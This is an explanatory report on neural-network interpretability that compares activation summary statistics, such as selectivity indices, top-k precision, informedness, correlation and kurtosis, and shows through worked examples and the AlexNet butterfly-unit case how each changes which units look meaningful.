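# How the choice of activation summary statistic changes which neurons look meaningful

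## Units, activations and what makes a unit look meaningful

An artificial neural network consists of many small units, and each unit produces a number, called its activation, for every input. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, try to work out what a unit's activations stand for. A unit can produce millions of activations, so researchers first use an activation summary statistic to reduce them to something a person can read, such as an average, a median or a list of the inputs with the highest activations. The choice of statistic affects which units look meaningful and what they seem to mean.

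Whether a unit looks like an object detector can depend on which images are examined. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found that the images that most strongly activated one unit in AlexNet, an early image-classification network, were almost all monarch butterflies. Judged by those images alone, the unit is a butterfly detector. But all the monarch images that the network had classified correctly were spread across the whole range of activations, down to zero. A threshold low enough to catch most of them also let in a great many images of other things, so the unit is a poor detector by this test.

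### Units and activations

A unit is any part of a network that produces one number, its activation, for each input or for each position within an input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) includes both single neurons and weighted combinations of neurons in its definition.

The simplest unit is a neuron. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function to get its activation. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which the previous layer outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 adds 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606 to get 0.666. The function here is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is also 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum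 is about −3.02, so its activation is zero.

Image networks also have channels. A channel slides one filter across the image and produces a number at each position, so its output is a map. Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers call the whole channel a neuron, while others use the word for a single position in the map. Language models have positions too, because they split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and a neuron produces a number for each token.

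Anyone who wants one number per image or phrase must therefore choose how to get it before summarizing the unit. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) took one random position from each image, because using the center would have favored whatever usually appears in the middle of a picture. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took the highest activation among the tokens of a phrase. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) discuss taking the mean or the maximum over a longer span and warn that this loses information, because after averaging over a French passage, one can no longer tell a unit for French nouns from a unit for French verbs.

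Once that choice is made, the data form a table with one row per input and one column per unit. Dey and colleagues' table for the image network InceptionV1 has a million rows and a column for each channel in the layer. For a language model, a row is usually a token. A summary statistic reduces one column to a single number or to a short list of rows.

### The shape of a column

Typically, most values in a column lie at or near zero and a few are large. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, measured this in ReLU versions of transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Before training, about half the activations in the language model T5-Base were above zero, as expected from random weights. After training, about 3 percent were. A few neurons that are always active and many that never are could produce the same average, so they also measured how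 often each neuron was active over 409,600 tokens. In the first layer, around 93.5 percent of neurons were active on fewer than one token in ten, a few were active about half the time, and none was dead.

Activations in newer language models are seldom exactly zero. Most of these models use smoother functions than ReLU in a gated layer, where each activation is the product of two numbers computed from the same input. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, say this results in many near-zero values. To test how much these values matter, they set the smallest activations to zero and found the largest share they could remove while the model kept 99 percent of its performance. That share tended to grow with model size.

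Gated neurons can also have large negative activations. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found activation distributions with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails on both sides. They count each neuron as two units because large positive and large negative values correspond to different directions in the input.

There are exceptions, and some depend on where in the layer the activation is measured. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) measures the sum before it enters the fixed function. Neurons that recur across separately trained copies of a model have very lopsided distributions, with values that are usually negative and occasionally very positive. The other neurons usually have a skew (a measure of lopsidedness) of about 0 and a kurtosis (how heavy the tails are) of about 3, the same as a bell curve. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025)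 also reports almost no skew for GPT-2, with a kurtosis between 3.6 and 4, so the tails are only somewhat heavier than a bell curve's. In a symmetrical column, the mean and median are nearly equal, and only the maximum is far from them.

A heavy-tailed activation distribution is weak evidence that a unit is meaningful. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) compares the shape of each unit's activation distribution with the unit's interpretability score. The score's correlation is 0.20 with skew, 0.15 with kurtosis and −0.09 with the mean.

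An invented example shows how the usual shape affects the common statistics. Suppose three units each receive a thousand inputs. Unit A gives 0 on 950 of them, 1 on 45 and 20 on the remaining 5. Unit B gives 0 on 700 and 0.5 on 300. Unit C gives 0.1 every time.

| Unit | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.145 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 0.150 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each statistic ranks a different unit highest. C has the highest median, although it gives the same value on every input and so doesn't distinguish between them. The median describes a unit's response to a typical input, and it is zero for any ReLU unit that is active on less than half of inputs. Li and colleagues found that nearly every neuron in the layer they examined was active this rarely, so the median could hardly rank them.

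The mean combines how often a unit is active with how strongly. Five inputs supply 100 of unit A's total of 145, yet unit B has a slightly higher mean because of its 300 weak activations. The maximum depends on a single row, and adding data can raise it but not lower it.

### Precision and recall of a unit

These statistics describe the numbers in a column without reference to any concept. To test whether a unit stands for butterflies, one also needs a label for every row (butterfly or no butterfly) and a threshold above which the unit counts as active. People often confuse the question of what strongly activating inputs have in common with the question of whether inputs that show a concept activate the unit. For a given concept, precision is the measure for the first question and recall is the measure for the second. Precision is the share of inputs above the threshold that show the concept,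 and recall is the share of inputs showing the concept that lie above the threshold.

Ten invented images are enough to show the difference.

| Image | Activation |
|---|---|
| Butterfly 1 | 9 |
| Butterfly 2 | 8 |
| Orange flower | 3 |
| Butterfly 3 | 2 |
| Autumn leaf | 1 |
| Tiger | 0.5 |
| Butterfly 4 | 0 |
| Butterfly 5 | 0 |
| Car | 0 |
| House | 0 |

With a threshold of 5, two images count as active and both show butterflies. Precision is 2 out of 2, and recall is 2 out of 5 because three butterflies lie below the threshold. If any activation above zero counts, six images are active and three of them show butterflies, so precision falls to 3 out of 6 and recall rises to 3 out of 5. No threshold can separate the last two butterflies from the car and the house.

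Someone who sees only the top two images can tell that precision is high at a high threshold but can't tell anything about recall, because the butterflies the unit misses are all further down the column. The AlexNet unit looked like a detector for the same reason.

Precision and recall together help a researcher judge whether they have picked the right concept for a unit. According to Gurnee and colleagues, low precision with high recall suggests that the unit responds to something broader than the concept, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall may mean that it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns when the label was French text.

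Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary unit is active on the dogs and the cat. The name "animal" has perfect precision, because every active picture shows an animal, but its recall is one half. The name "dog" has perfect recall, but its precision is two thirds. Of the names they try, only "pet" has perfect precision and recall.

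Some papers swap the two terms, which makes results hard to compare. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the difference to what each paper treats as the prediction. The definitions above use the unit to predict whether the concept is present. One can equally use a written description to predict whether the unit will be active, which swaps false alarms and misses. Huang and colleagues do this, as do Oikarinen and colleagues in their main analysis.

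Suppose a unit's description is "years between 2000 and 2003". If the unit gives zero on "2001", the description has made a false prediction, which lowers precision as Huang and colleagues define it. If the unit is instead scored as a detector of those years, the same error is a miss and lowers recall. If the unit is active on "pizza", recall falls under Huang and colleagues' definition, and precision falls under the other. Both conventions are legitimate, but what one paper reports as high recall may be what another calls high precision.

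*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) says a unit has specificity if the concept is usually present when the unit is active, and sensitivity if the unit is usually active when the concept is present. These correspond to precision and recall. Gale and colleagues instead use specificity in its standard statistical sense, the share of inputs without the concept that fall below the threshold. When a concept is rare, a unit can score very well on that measure and still have poor precision.

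### Polysemantic units, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts rather than just one, as in the examples so far. Bricken and colleagues mention a neuron in an image network that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, they found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A list of the strongest examples for such a unit may contain only the concept that activates it most strongly. A unit that responds to exactly one concept is called monosemantic, though Gurnee and colleagues concede that this depends on what counts as a single concept.

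Superposition is a common explanation for why one neuron responds to several features (properties of the input). The network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work if most features are absent from most inputs, because few of them then interfere with each other. Superposition is probably not the only cause. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different next word. If the neuron is active for only one feature, the model predicts the next word with certainty in a quarter of cases and splits its probability equally among three words in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is active for two features, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favors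 the neuron that responds to two features because its loss is lower.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to recover the separate features. An SAE is a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few components from a large set. These components are called latents, and each one is a unit with its own column in the table. Training penalizes both reconstruction error and the total activation of the latents, and the second penalty keeps most latents at zero on any given input. In their main run, Bricken and colleagues turned a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, a concept they could not find in any single neuron.

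It is less clear now than in 2023 that researchers should study learned components instead of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined transcoders, which are related to SAEs and learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input. Two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, between 57 and 83 percent of transcoder activations came from components that closely matched a single neuron. Researchers therefore still use both kinds of unit, and they have to choose a summary statistic with either.

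### Why safety researchers want units they can name

If researchers knew what concept a unit stood for, they could watch for that concept inside a running model as well as in its output. Bricken and colleagues list this monitoring as one use of a good set of features, along with changing a model's behavior by changing a feature's value. Huang and colleagues add safety assessments and bias detection, and they warn that an appealing but wrong description would seriously harm all these uses. Monitoring depends heavily on recall. A unit's strongest examples may all show a dangerous concept even though the unit stays at zero on most inputs that contain it.

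## Choosing a statistic to rank units

A researcher who wants to find the unit for a concept usually can't inspect every candidate. GPT2-medium, a small language model studied in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, has 98,304 neurons. The usual approach is to compute one number per unit, sort the units by it and look closely at the first few. Units far down the list get no further attention, so a poor choice of statistic can hide the best unit as well as promote a bad one.

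### From many positions to one number per input

Most ranking statistics start from one activation per input, so researchers first have to pool a unit's activations across positions. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, averaged over all the positions in a channel's map. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, did the same and specified that they averaged after applying the activation function. The order matters because a map with 4 at half its positions and −4 at the other half averages 0 before ReLU, but 2 after ReLU sets the negative values to zero.

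The main alternative to averaging over positions is to keep only the maximum. Suppose one channel's activation is 9.8 at one of 49 positions and 0 at the rest, while another's is 0.5 at all of them. The mean ranks the second channel higher (0.5 against 0.2), but the maximum ranks the first higher (9.8 against 0.5). The mean suits concepts that fill the whole input, such as the language of a text, while the maximum suits concepts that occupy a small part of it, such as a bird in a landscape.

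Maximum activations are hard to compare between inputs of different lengths. If a unit is active by accident on one token in a thousand, about 2 percent of 24-token texts contain such a token, but 40 percent of 512-token texts do.

Gurnee and colleagues pooled activations differently depending on where they expected to find the concept. They averaged over the whole sequence to find neurons for a natural language. They excluded the first 50 tokens from the average for programming languages, because source files often begin with a license or other standard text. They used only the last token for compound words such as "social security", and only the surname tokens for facts about a person.

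### An example with three units

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 inputs, of which 100 belong to class A, and three units give these activations:

| Inputs | Unit P | Unit Q | Unit R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 inputs of class A | 10 on ten of them, 0 on ninety | 2 | 5 |
| 9,900 other inputs | 0 | 6 on fifty of them, 1 on the rest | 6 on the 100 inputs of class B, 0 on the rest |

P is active only on A but misses 90 percent of it. Q is more active on A than on almost anything else, apart from fifty inputs on which it is more active still. R is strongly active on all of A and on all of an unrelated class B. Which of them is the best detector of A depends on the statistic:

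| Statistic for class A | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A in the top 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Class selectivity index | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Mean difference | 1.00 | 0.97 | 4.94 |
| Median difference | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Correlation with the label | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.990 |

### Comparing averages

The class mean difference is the simplest of these statistics:

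mean difference = mean(A) − mean(rest)

mean(A) is the average activation over the inputs in class A, and mean(rest) is the average over all other inputs. R ranks first because its activation is 5 on every A input, and its hundred activations on B raise the average of the other 9,900 inputs by only 0.06. P has ten very strong activations among a hundred A inputs, while Q is slightly higher on all hundred, but they get nearly the same score because the mean difference can't distinguish between these patterns.

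The mean difference also depends on the unit's scale, which can be arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. Doing this to P would raise its mean difference to 10 and rank it above R.

The class selectivity index removes the effect of scale. Morcos and colleagues adapted it from similar indices in neuroscience:

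class selectivity index = (highest class mean − mean of the other classes) / (highest class mean + mean of the other classes)

The index is 0 if the unit's average activation is the same for every class and 1 if the unit is active for only one class. The table uses A instead of the class with the highest mean, so that all three units are compared on the same class. P has an index of 1 because it is never active outside A. Its index would still be 1 if it gave 0.001 on a single A input and 0 on everything else, because the index doesn't measure how strong the activations are or how much of the class the unit misses.

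Q has a low index because of its constant background activation of 1. Subtracting 1 from all of Q's activations would raise the index from 0.32 to 0.95, even though the next layer could compensate by adjusting its biases. The mean difference and the correlation would stay the same.

R has an index of 0.98 even though it is active on two classes. The original definition uses the class with the highest mean, which is B for R, and also gives 0.98. That value doesn't show that R responds to A as well. If a unit is equally active on *k* out of *C* classes and inactive on the others, its index is (*C* − *k*) / (*C* + *k* − 2). ImageNet, a standard image dataset, has 1,000 classes, so a unit equally active on ten of them gets 0.98. In a dataset with ten classes, a unit equally active on two gets only 0.80. An index near 1 is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a single meaning when there are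 many classes, and values from datasets with different numbers of classes aren't comparable.

Another limitation, which Morcos and colleagues point out, is that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low index. They repeated their analysis with mutual information, which measures how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the class, and got similar results. Leavitt and Morcos chose the index partly because it is differentiable, so they could add it to the training objective and push a network's selectivity up or down. This isn't possible with a statistic that counts inputs. They also added a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a unit is never active.

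The index can fall far outside the range 0 to 1 when class means are negative, which can happen with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. If the highest class mean is 0.10 and the mean of the others is −0.08, the index is 0.18 / 0.02, or 9. If the highest class mean is 0.06 instead, the index is 0.14 / −0.02, or −7. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses absolute values in the denominator for a network with GELU units. This keeps the index between 0 and 1, but any unit with a positive highest mean and a negative comparison mean gets almost exactly 1, even if the two means are only 0.001 and −0.001. The paper also compares the highest class mean with the average of all classes, including the highest, so with ten classes, a unit that is active for only one of them gets 0.82 instead of 1.

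The median difference replaces both means with medians:

median difference = median(A) − median(rest)

A few extreme inputs can't change the median difference. If Q gave 6,000 instead of 6 on its fifty unrelated inputs, its mean difference would fall from 0.97 to about −29, while its median difference would still be 1. For the same reason, the median difference can miss high activations on many inputs outside A. R would keep its score of 5 even if it gave 6 on nearly half of those inputs.

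P's median difference is zero because, like many sparse units, it is inactive on most inputs both inside and outside class A. But a unit can be inactive on most inputs and still have a large median difference. The AlexNet unit that looked like a butterfly detector gave exactly zero on 596,734 images, about 83 percent of those that Gale and colleagues recorded, so its overall median is zero. It gave zero on only 72 of the 1,241 monarch butterfly images, so its median for monarchs is above zero. A positive median difference means that at least half of the class has activations above the median for other inputs, so it is a crude test of recall.

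Medians are most useful when an experimenter presents the same input repeatedly to a noisy neuron, because one unusual response has little effect on the median. A trained network normally gives the same activation each time it receives the same input, so there is much less reason to prefer medians.

### Looking at the strongest activations

The class share of the top-k examples depends only on the inputs that activate a unit most:

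top-k share = (number of A inputs among the *k* strongest) / *k*

Gale and colleagues found the most common class among the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly. This approximated an earlier method that counted a unit as an object detector if that class made up more than 75 percent of the strongest images. The statistic works for activations on any scale and needs labels for only a few examples. In the table, P's ten strongest inputs are all from A, and Q's are all among its fifty unrelated inputs. R's are all from B, so its activation of 5 on all hundred A inputs doesn't count.

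Changing *k* can reverse the ranking. A makes up 67 percent of the 150 strongest inputs for Q, 33 percent for R and about 8 percent for P. P's share is low because only ten inputs activate it above zero, and inputs drawn at random from the thousands tied at zero fill the other 140 places.

Dataset size has a similar effect. With 10,000 inputs, P's top-60 share is about 17 percent. With 100,000 inputs in the same proportions, P would be active on a hundred A inputs and its top-60 share would be 100 percent, although the unit hadn't changed. Class size matters too, since a class with 30 inputs can't fill more than half of the top 60.

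Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, combined a top-k list with weights. They kept at most 100 images, each with at least 70 percent of the unit's maximum activation, and weighted each image by its activation divided by the maximum. A class's share is then its total weight divided by the total weight of all the images kept. From these shares they computed

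selectivity = (*N* − *M*) / (*N* − 1)

where *N* is the number of images kept and *M* is the smallest number of classes whose shares add up to a chosen level. They also call this a class selectivity index, although it is unrelated to the formula that Morcos and colleagues used. It is 1 if one class is enough. With 100 images, it is still 0.99 if two classes are needed, so the list of classes is more informative than the index.

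Another way to deal with dataset size is to use a fixed fraction of examples instead of a fixed number. The researcher sets each unit's threshold at a high quantile of its own activations, such as the value that only 1 percent of them exceed, and measures precision and recall above it. Intersection over union combines precision and recall by dividing the number of A inputs above the threshold by the number of inputs that are in A, above the threshold, or both. Network Dissection, which Gale and colleagues describe, applies this measure to pixels. It compares the part of an image where a channel is active with the part that shows a labeled concept, and counts the channel as a detector if the score is above 0.04.

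The scores still depend on the exact fraction chosen. With a threshold at the top 1 percent, intersection over union is 0.10 for P and 0 for both Q and R, whose A inputs all fall at or below their thresholds. At the top 2 percent, it stays at 0.10 for P but rises to 0.67 for Q and 0.50 for R. A unit for a common concept needs a lower threshold than a unit for a rare one, so no single quantile suits every unit.

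Tail-weighted measures avoid a sharp cutoff. They count every activation but raise it to a power *p*, which gives stronger activations more weight:

weighted share of A = (sum of activation^*p* over A) / (sum of activation^*p* over all inputs)

If *p* is 0, this is simply the share of active inputs that belong to A. As *p* grows, the weighted share approaches A's share of the inputs with the very highest activation. Between these extremes, the example gives:

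| Power | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 1.9% | 45% |
| 2 | 100% | 3.3% | 41% |
| 4 | 100% | 2.1% | 33% |

Higher powers steadily reduce R's share because B activates it slightly more than A does. For Q, squaring the activations reduces the weight of its thousands of 1s, which raises A's share, but at the fourth power the fifty 6s dominate. P always scores 100 percent because these measures, like the top-k share, don't lower a unit's score for missing most of a class.

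A power of 1 makes sense when a unit has a linear effect on the output, because an activation of 10 then contributes ten times as much as an activation of 1. The weighted share is then the fraction of the unit's total contribution that comes from A. Bricken and colleagues used this weighting to judge whether the weak activations of their Arabic-script latent mattered, and found that most of its total activation came from Arabic text. They note that the argument is strong for their one-layer model and less certain for deeper ones. For units with negative values, the formula needs absolute values, since positive and negative activations can otherwise cancel when *p* is odd.

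### Thresholds and correlations

Maximum informedness treats the unit as a yes-or-no detector and gives it the best possible threshold:

maximum informedness = the highest value of (recall + specificity − 1) at any threshold

Specificity here is the share of inputs outside A that fall below the threshold. Random guessing has an informedness of 0, and a perfect detector has 1. P's informedness is at most 0.10 because it misses 90 of the 100 A inputs. Q detects every A input with a threshold between 1 and 2, and R does with a threshold between 0 and 5. On the 9,900 inputs outside A, Q then has 50 false alarms and R has 100, so Q scores slightly higher. Q's false alarms are three times as strong as its correct detections, but this doesn't affect its score because only the order of the activations matters.

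Informedness can be high even when precision is poor. Only 67 percent of the inputs above Q's threshold and 50 percent of those above R's belong to A. The problem gets worse for rarer classes. Monarch butterflies made up 1,241 of the 721,536 images that Gale and colleagues recorded. A unit with a recall and a specificity of 0.9 for monarchs would have an informedness of 0.8, but fewer than 2 percent of the images above its threshold would be monarchs.

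Gale and colleagues also used a much stricter measure, recall at perfect precision, which is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more strongly than any image from another class. P scores 0.10, while Q and R score 0. A single mislabeled image at the top of the list can reduce this measure to zero, so they also calculated recall at 95 percent precision.

The correlation between activation and label, which is 1 for inputs in A and 0 for the rest, takes both the order and the size of the activations into account. It can be written in terms of the mean difference:

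correlation = (mean(A) − mean(rest)) × √(π(1 − π)) / *s*

π is the share of inputs that belong to A, and *s* is the standard deviation of all the unit's activations, which removes the effect of scale when we divide by it. R ranks first because its mean difference is about five times as large as the others', while its standard deviation is only two to two and a half times as large. Q ranks last because its fifty activations of 6 account for 92 percent of its variance. If Q and R output only 1 above their best thresholds and 0 below, their correlations would be 0.81 and 0.70. Their order reverses because a strong false alarm lowers the correlation more than a weak one does.

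Bricken and colleagues used correlation because it measures sensitivity and specificity together and takes magnitude into account. Their Arabic-script latent had a correlation of 0.74 with an automatic test for Arabic script over 40 million tokens.

Correlation depends heavily on how common the class is. The imaginary detector with 0.9 recall and 0.9 specificity would have a correlation of 0.80 if half of the images were monarchs, but only 0.11 with the actual proportion of monarchs. Its informedness would be 0.8 in both cases. Correlation is therefore a better guide to how a unit will perform on data like the sample, and informedness is easier to compare between classes of different sizes.

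Every statistic that uses labels also depends on which inputs serve as negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a search for a neuron that responds to politicians. A neuron for politics in general will look just as good if the dataset contains only people's names, and so will a neuron for people in general if the dataset contains politicians and random tokens, because few random tokens refer to people. The researcher has to include inputs that distinguish the possible meanings, because a better formula can't make up for their absence.

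The mean difference, the statistic that takes the least compute, may be enough to produce a shortlist. Gurnee and colleagues ranked neurons by several statistics and tested how well the top neuron could detect a concept, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The average score was 0.832 for the mean difference, 0.831 for mutual information and 0.832 for the F-statistic, which with two groups ranks units in the same order as the absolute size of the correlation. But they had already used the mean difference to narrow each layer to at most 1,024 neurons, so the comparison couldn't reveal good neurons that the mean difference had missed. They suggest using a fast statistic to find candidates and a slower method to verify them.

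### Statistics that need no labels

Researchers can also rank units by the shape of their activation distributions. This requires no list of concepts, but it can show only that a unit responds unusually strongly to a few inputs, and not what those inputs have in common. Two such measures are common in neuroscience. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, so a bell curve scores 0:

excess kurtosis = mean((activation − mean)⁴) / *s*⁴ − 3

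*Deep Gated Hebbian Predictive Coding Accounts for Emergence of Complex Neural Response* uses it to measure how selective a model neuron is across a set of images.

Lifetime sparseness compares the square of a unit's average activation with the average of its squared activations. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* takes the formula from the neuroscientists Vinje and Gallant:

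lifetime sparseness = (1 − mean(activation)² / mean(activation²)) / (1 − 1/*n*)

where *n* is the number of inputs. It is 0 if the unit responds equally to every input and 1 if it responds to only one. For a unit that is either on or off, it is roughly the share of inputs on which the unit is off. The same formula gives population sparseness when one applies it to all the units' responses to a single input. In the table of inputs and units, lifetime sparseness describes a column and population sparseness describes a row.

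The two measures disagree about the example units:

| Statistic | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 995 | 167 | 47 |
| Lifetime sparseness | 0.999 | 0.11 | 0.98 |

Q has a higher kurtosis than R but a far lower lifetime sparseness. Kurtosis measures distances from the unit's mean, so Q's constant background doesn't affect it and the fifty activations of 6 stand out. Lifetime sparseness measures distances from zero, so Q counts as always active. The right choice depends on whether the background activation matters to the rest of the network.

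Kurtosis is very sensitive to rare events. A unit that is active on one input out of 10,000 has an excess kurtosis of about 9,995, ten times as high as P's, even if that one input is a corrupted file. Kurtosis also doesn't distinguish unusually high activations from unusually low ones. A unit that gives 10 on everything except ten inputs, where it gives 0, has the same kurtosis as P, but its lifetime sparseness is only 0.001. Skewness would also separate the two units because it uses third powers instead of fourth powers, which makes it positive for P and negative for the other unit.

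Lifetime sparseness can be misleading when activations are negative. A unit that gives 5 on half the inputs and −5 on the other half has a mean of zero, so the formula gives it the highest possible score even though it is active on every input. *Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Ensemble Patterns of Ca2+ Activity* uses a version with absolute values, which would give this unit a score of 0.

Definitions also vary between papers. *Computations that sustain neural feature selectivity across processing stages* uses the variance divided by the squared mean, which ranks units in the same order as lifetime sparseness but is not capped at 1. The paper uses this measure rather than the range between the lowest and highest response because the measure takes every response into account. In *Development of monotonic neuronal tuning in the monkey inferotemporal cortex*, smaller values of sparseness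 mean that a neuron is more selective. That study also reports kurtosis and the number of stimuli that produce more than half of a neuron's maximum response. This count is easy to understand, but it depends on a single maximum. For P, Q and R it would be 10, 50 and 200.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* measures the skewness and kurtosis of each neuron over 100 million tokens. It converts each value to a percentile within the neuron's layer so that neurons can be compared across layers and models. The study selected recurring neurons by their correlations between models and looked at their distributions only afterward, so the heavy tails of these neurons don't mean that most heavy-tailed neurons are recurring or meaningful.

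Kurtosis depends heavily on whether it is measured on the sum before the fixed function, as in the study, or on the activation after it. Suppose a neuron's sums follow a bell curve centered two standard deviations below zero. Their kurtosis is 3, using the definition that does not subtract 3. After ReLU, the neuron is active on about 2 percent of tokens and its kurtosis is about 190. Ranking neurons by kurtosis after ReLU would place this neuron well above one whose sums are centered at zero, even if neither responds to any recognizable concept.

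## Checking a ranking against other measures

The top-ranked units tend to look convincing because ranking by a statistic favors units that show the pattern it measures. Researchers can check a ranking by scoring the same units with other statistics, or by removing the units from the network and seeing what changes.

### One network under several measures

Gale and colleagues made the most direct comparison of statistics. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that the network classified correctly. They recorded units from the last three hidden layers, with 233 from the convolutional layer conv5, 2,738 from fc6 and 2,239 from fc7. Each fc6 and fc7 unit gives one number per image. The researchers scored every unit by its class selectivity index, precision among the 60 images that activated it most, recall at 100 and 95 percent precision, and maximum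 informedness. They also looked for units that activate more strongly on every image of one class than on any other image. They found none in AlexNet, although earlier work had found such units in small networks trained to recall lists of words.

In fc7, 1,487 units had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a top-60 precision above 0.9. The best recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for unit fc7.255, which also favors monarch butterflies. Depending on the measure, two thirds of the layer's units count as highly selective, or fewer than 1 percent, or none.

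The units with the highest index and the units with the highest precision are different ones. In this table, precision is the share among the 100 strongest images:

| Unit | Why it is listed | Class selectivity index | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| fc7.31 | highest index in fc7 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| fc6.582 | highest index in fc6 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| conv5.78 | highest index in conv5 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| fc7.255 | highest precision in fc7 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
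| fc6.1199 | highest precision in fc6 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| conv5.0 | highest precision in conv5 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

An index of 0.9 requires only that a unit's mean activation for one class be 19 times its average for the others, and that average is low when most images give zero. Several classes can meet this condition for the same unit. In fc7, the average index was 0.848 for each unit's highest class and 0.831 for its second-highest. Unit fc7.0 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. The most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was orangutans, at 14 percent.

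Across all units, the index had a correlation of 0.38 with precision, 0.14 with maximum informedness, and 0.09 with recall at 95 percent precision. A shortlist made with one of these measures would therefore leave out many of the units that another would choose.

### Generated images and bus detectors

Gale and colleagues also tested whether units that people can interpret are selective. They used activation maximization, which generates images that activate a unit as strongly as possible, to make 100 images for each of 3,299 units. Five or six people judged whether the images in each set had an object, animal or place in common. They answered yes 71 percent of the time for output units, which are each trained to represent one class, but only 21 to 22 percent of the time for units in conv5 and fc6.

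At least 80 percent of the viewers saw an object in the images for 59 percent of the output units, 4.3 percent of the conv5 units and 3.1 percent of the fc6 units. Even for these hidden units, the names people gave often disagreed with the other measures. The names matched the class of the strongest real image for 34 percent of these conv5 units and 23 percent of these fc6 units. They matched the class with the highest index for none of these conv5 units and 19 percent of these fc6 units. For example, people saw dogs in the images for unit conv5.183, and its strongest real image was a flat-coated retriever, but its highest class mean was for monitors. The conv5 match percentages are rough because only about 11 conv5 units passed the 80 percent test.

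The last comparison used two other image networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Network Dissection, which matches the active area of a channel to labeled objects, had identified 49 of their units as bus detectors. Gale and colleagues tested these units on 100,000 ImageNet images, including 300 from the three bus classes. Every unit was active on at least 93 percent of the bus images and had a higher mean activation for buses than for everything else. But no unit had more than 58 bus images among the 100 that activated it most strongly, and several had none.

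This is weaker evidence against Network Dissection than it seems. Only 0.3 percent of the images were of buses, so a precision of 0.45 is 150 times what chance would give. ImageNet also gives each photograph a single label, so a street scene with a bus in it can count as an error. The units with no buses among their strongest images are harder to defend.

### How rare butterflies affect the result

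Unit fc6.1199, the butterfly unit from the start of this report, has a selectivity index of 0.92 and a maximum informedness of 0.82. Of the 60 images that activate it most strongly, 59 are monarchs, for a precision of 0.98. Gale and colleagues nevertheless conclude that calling it a butterfly detector is a mistake. They point out that those 59 images are only 5 percent of the 1,241 monarch images, that some monarchs don't activate the unit at all, and that over 99 percent of the images above its best threshold show something else.

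We can learn little about the unit from the 5 percent figure, because a list of 60 images can't contain more than 60 monarchs. Even a perfect detector would have almost the same recall at that threshold. The unit does miss the 72 monarchs with zero activation, but they are only 6 percent of the class.

The 99 percent false alarm rate that Gale and colleagues report is the share of images above the threshold that aren't monarchs, or 1 minus precision. In their methods, they define the rate differently, as the share of non-monarch images that lie above the threshold. The reported figure is high partly because monarchs make up only 0.17 percent of the data.

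Suppose the unit catches 90 percent of the monarchs and lets in 8 percent of the other images, which would give the reported informedness of 0.82:

| | Above threshold | Below threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 1,117 | 124 |
| Other images | 57,624 | 662,671 |

About 98 percent of the images above the threshold are still not monarchs. If half of all the images were monarchs, only 8 percent of those above the same threshold for the same unit would be false alarms. With the actual proportions, more than 99.8 percent of the other images would have to fall below the threshold for monarchs to be the majority above it.

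The published figure also seems slightly too high. Gale and colleagues give over 99 percent for the unit with the highest informedness too, another monarch unit with a score of 0.91. With that score, at most 9 percent of non-monarch images can be above the threshold. Even if every monarch image were above it too, non-monarch images would make up no more than about 98 percent of the images above it.

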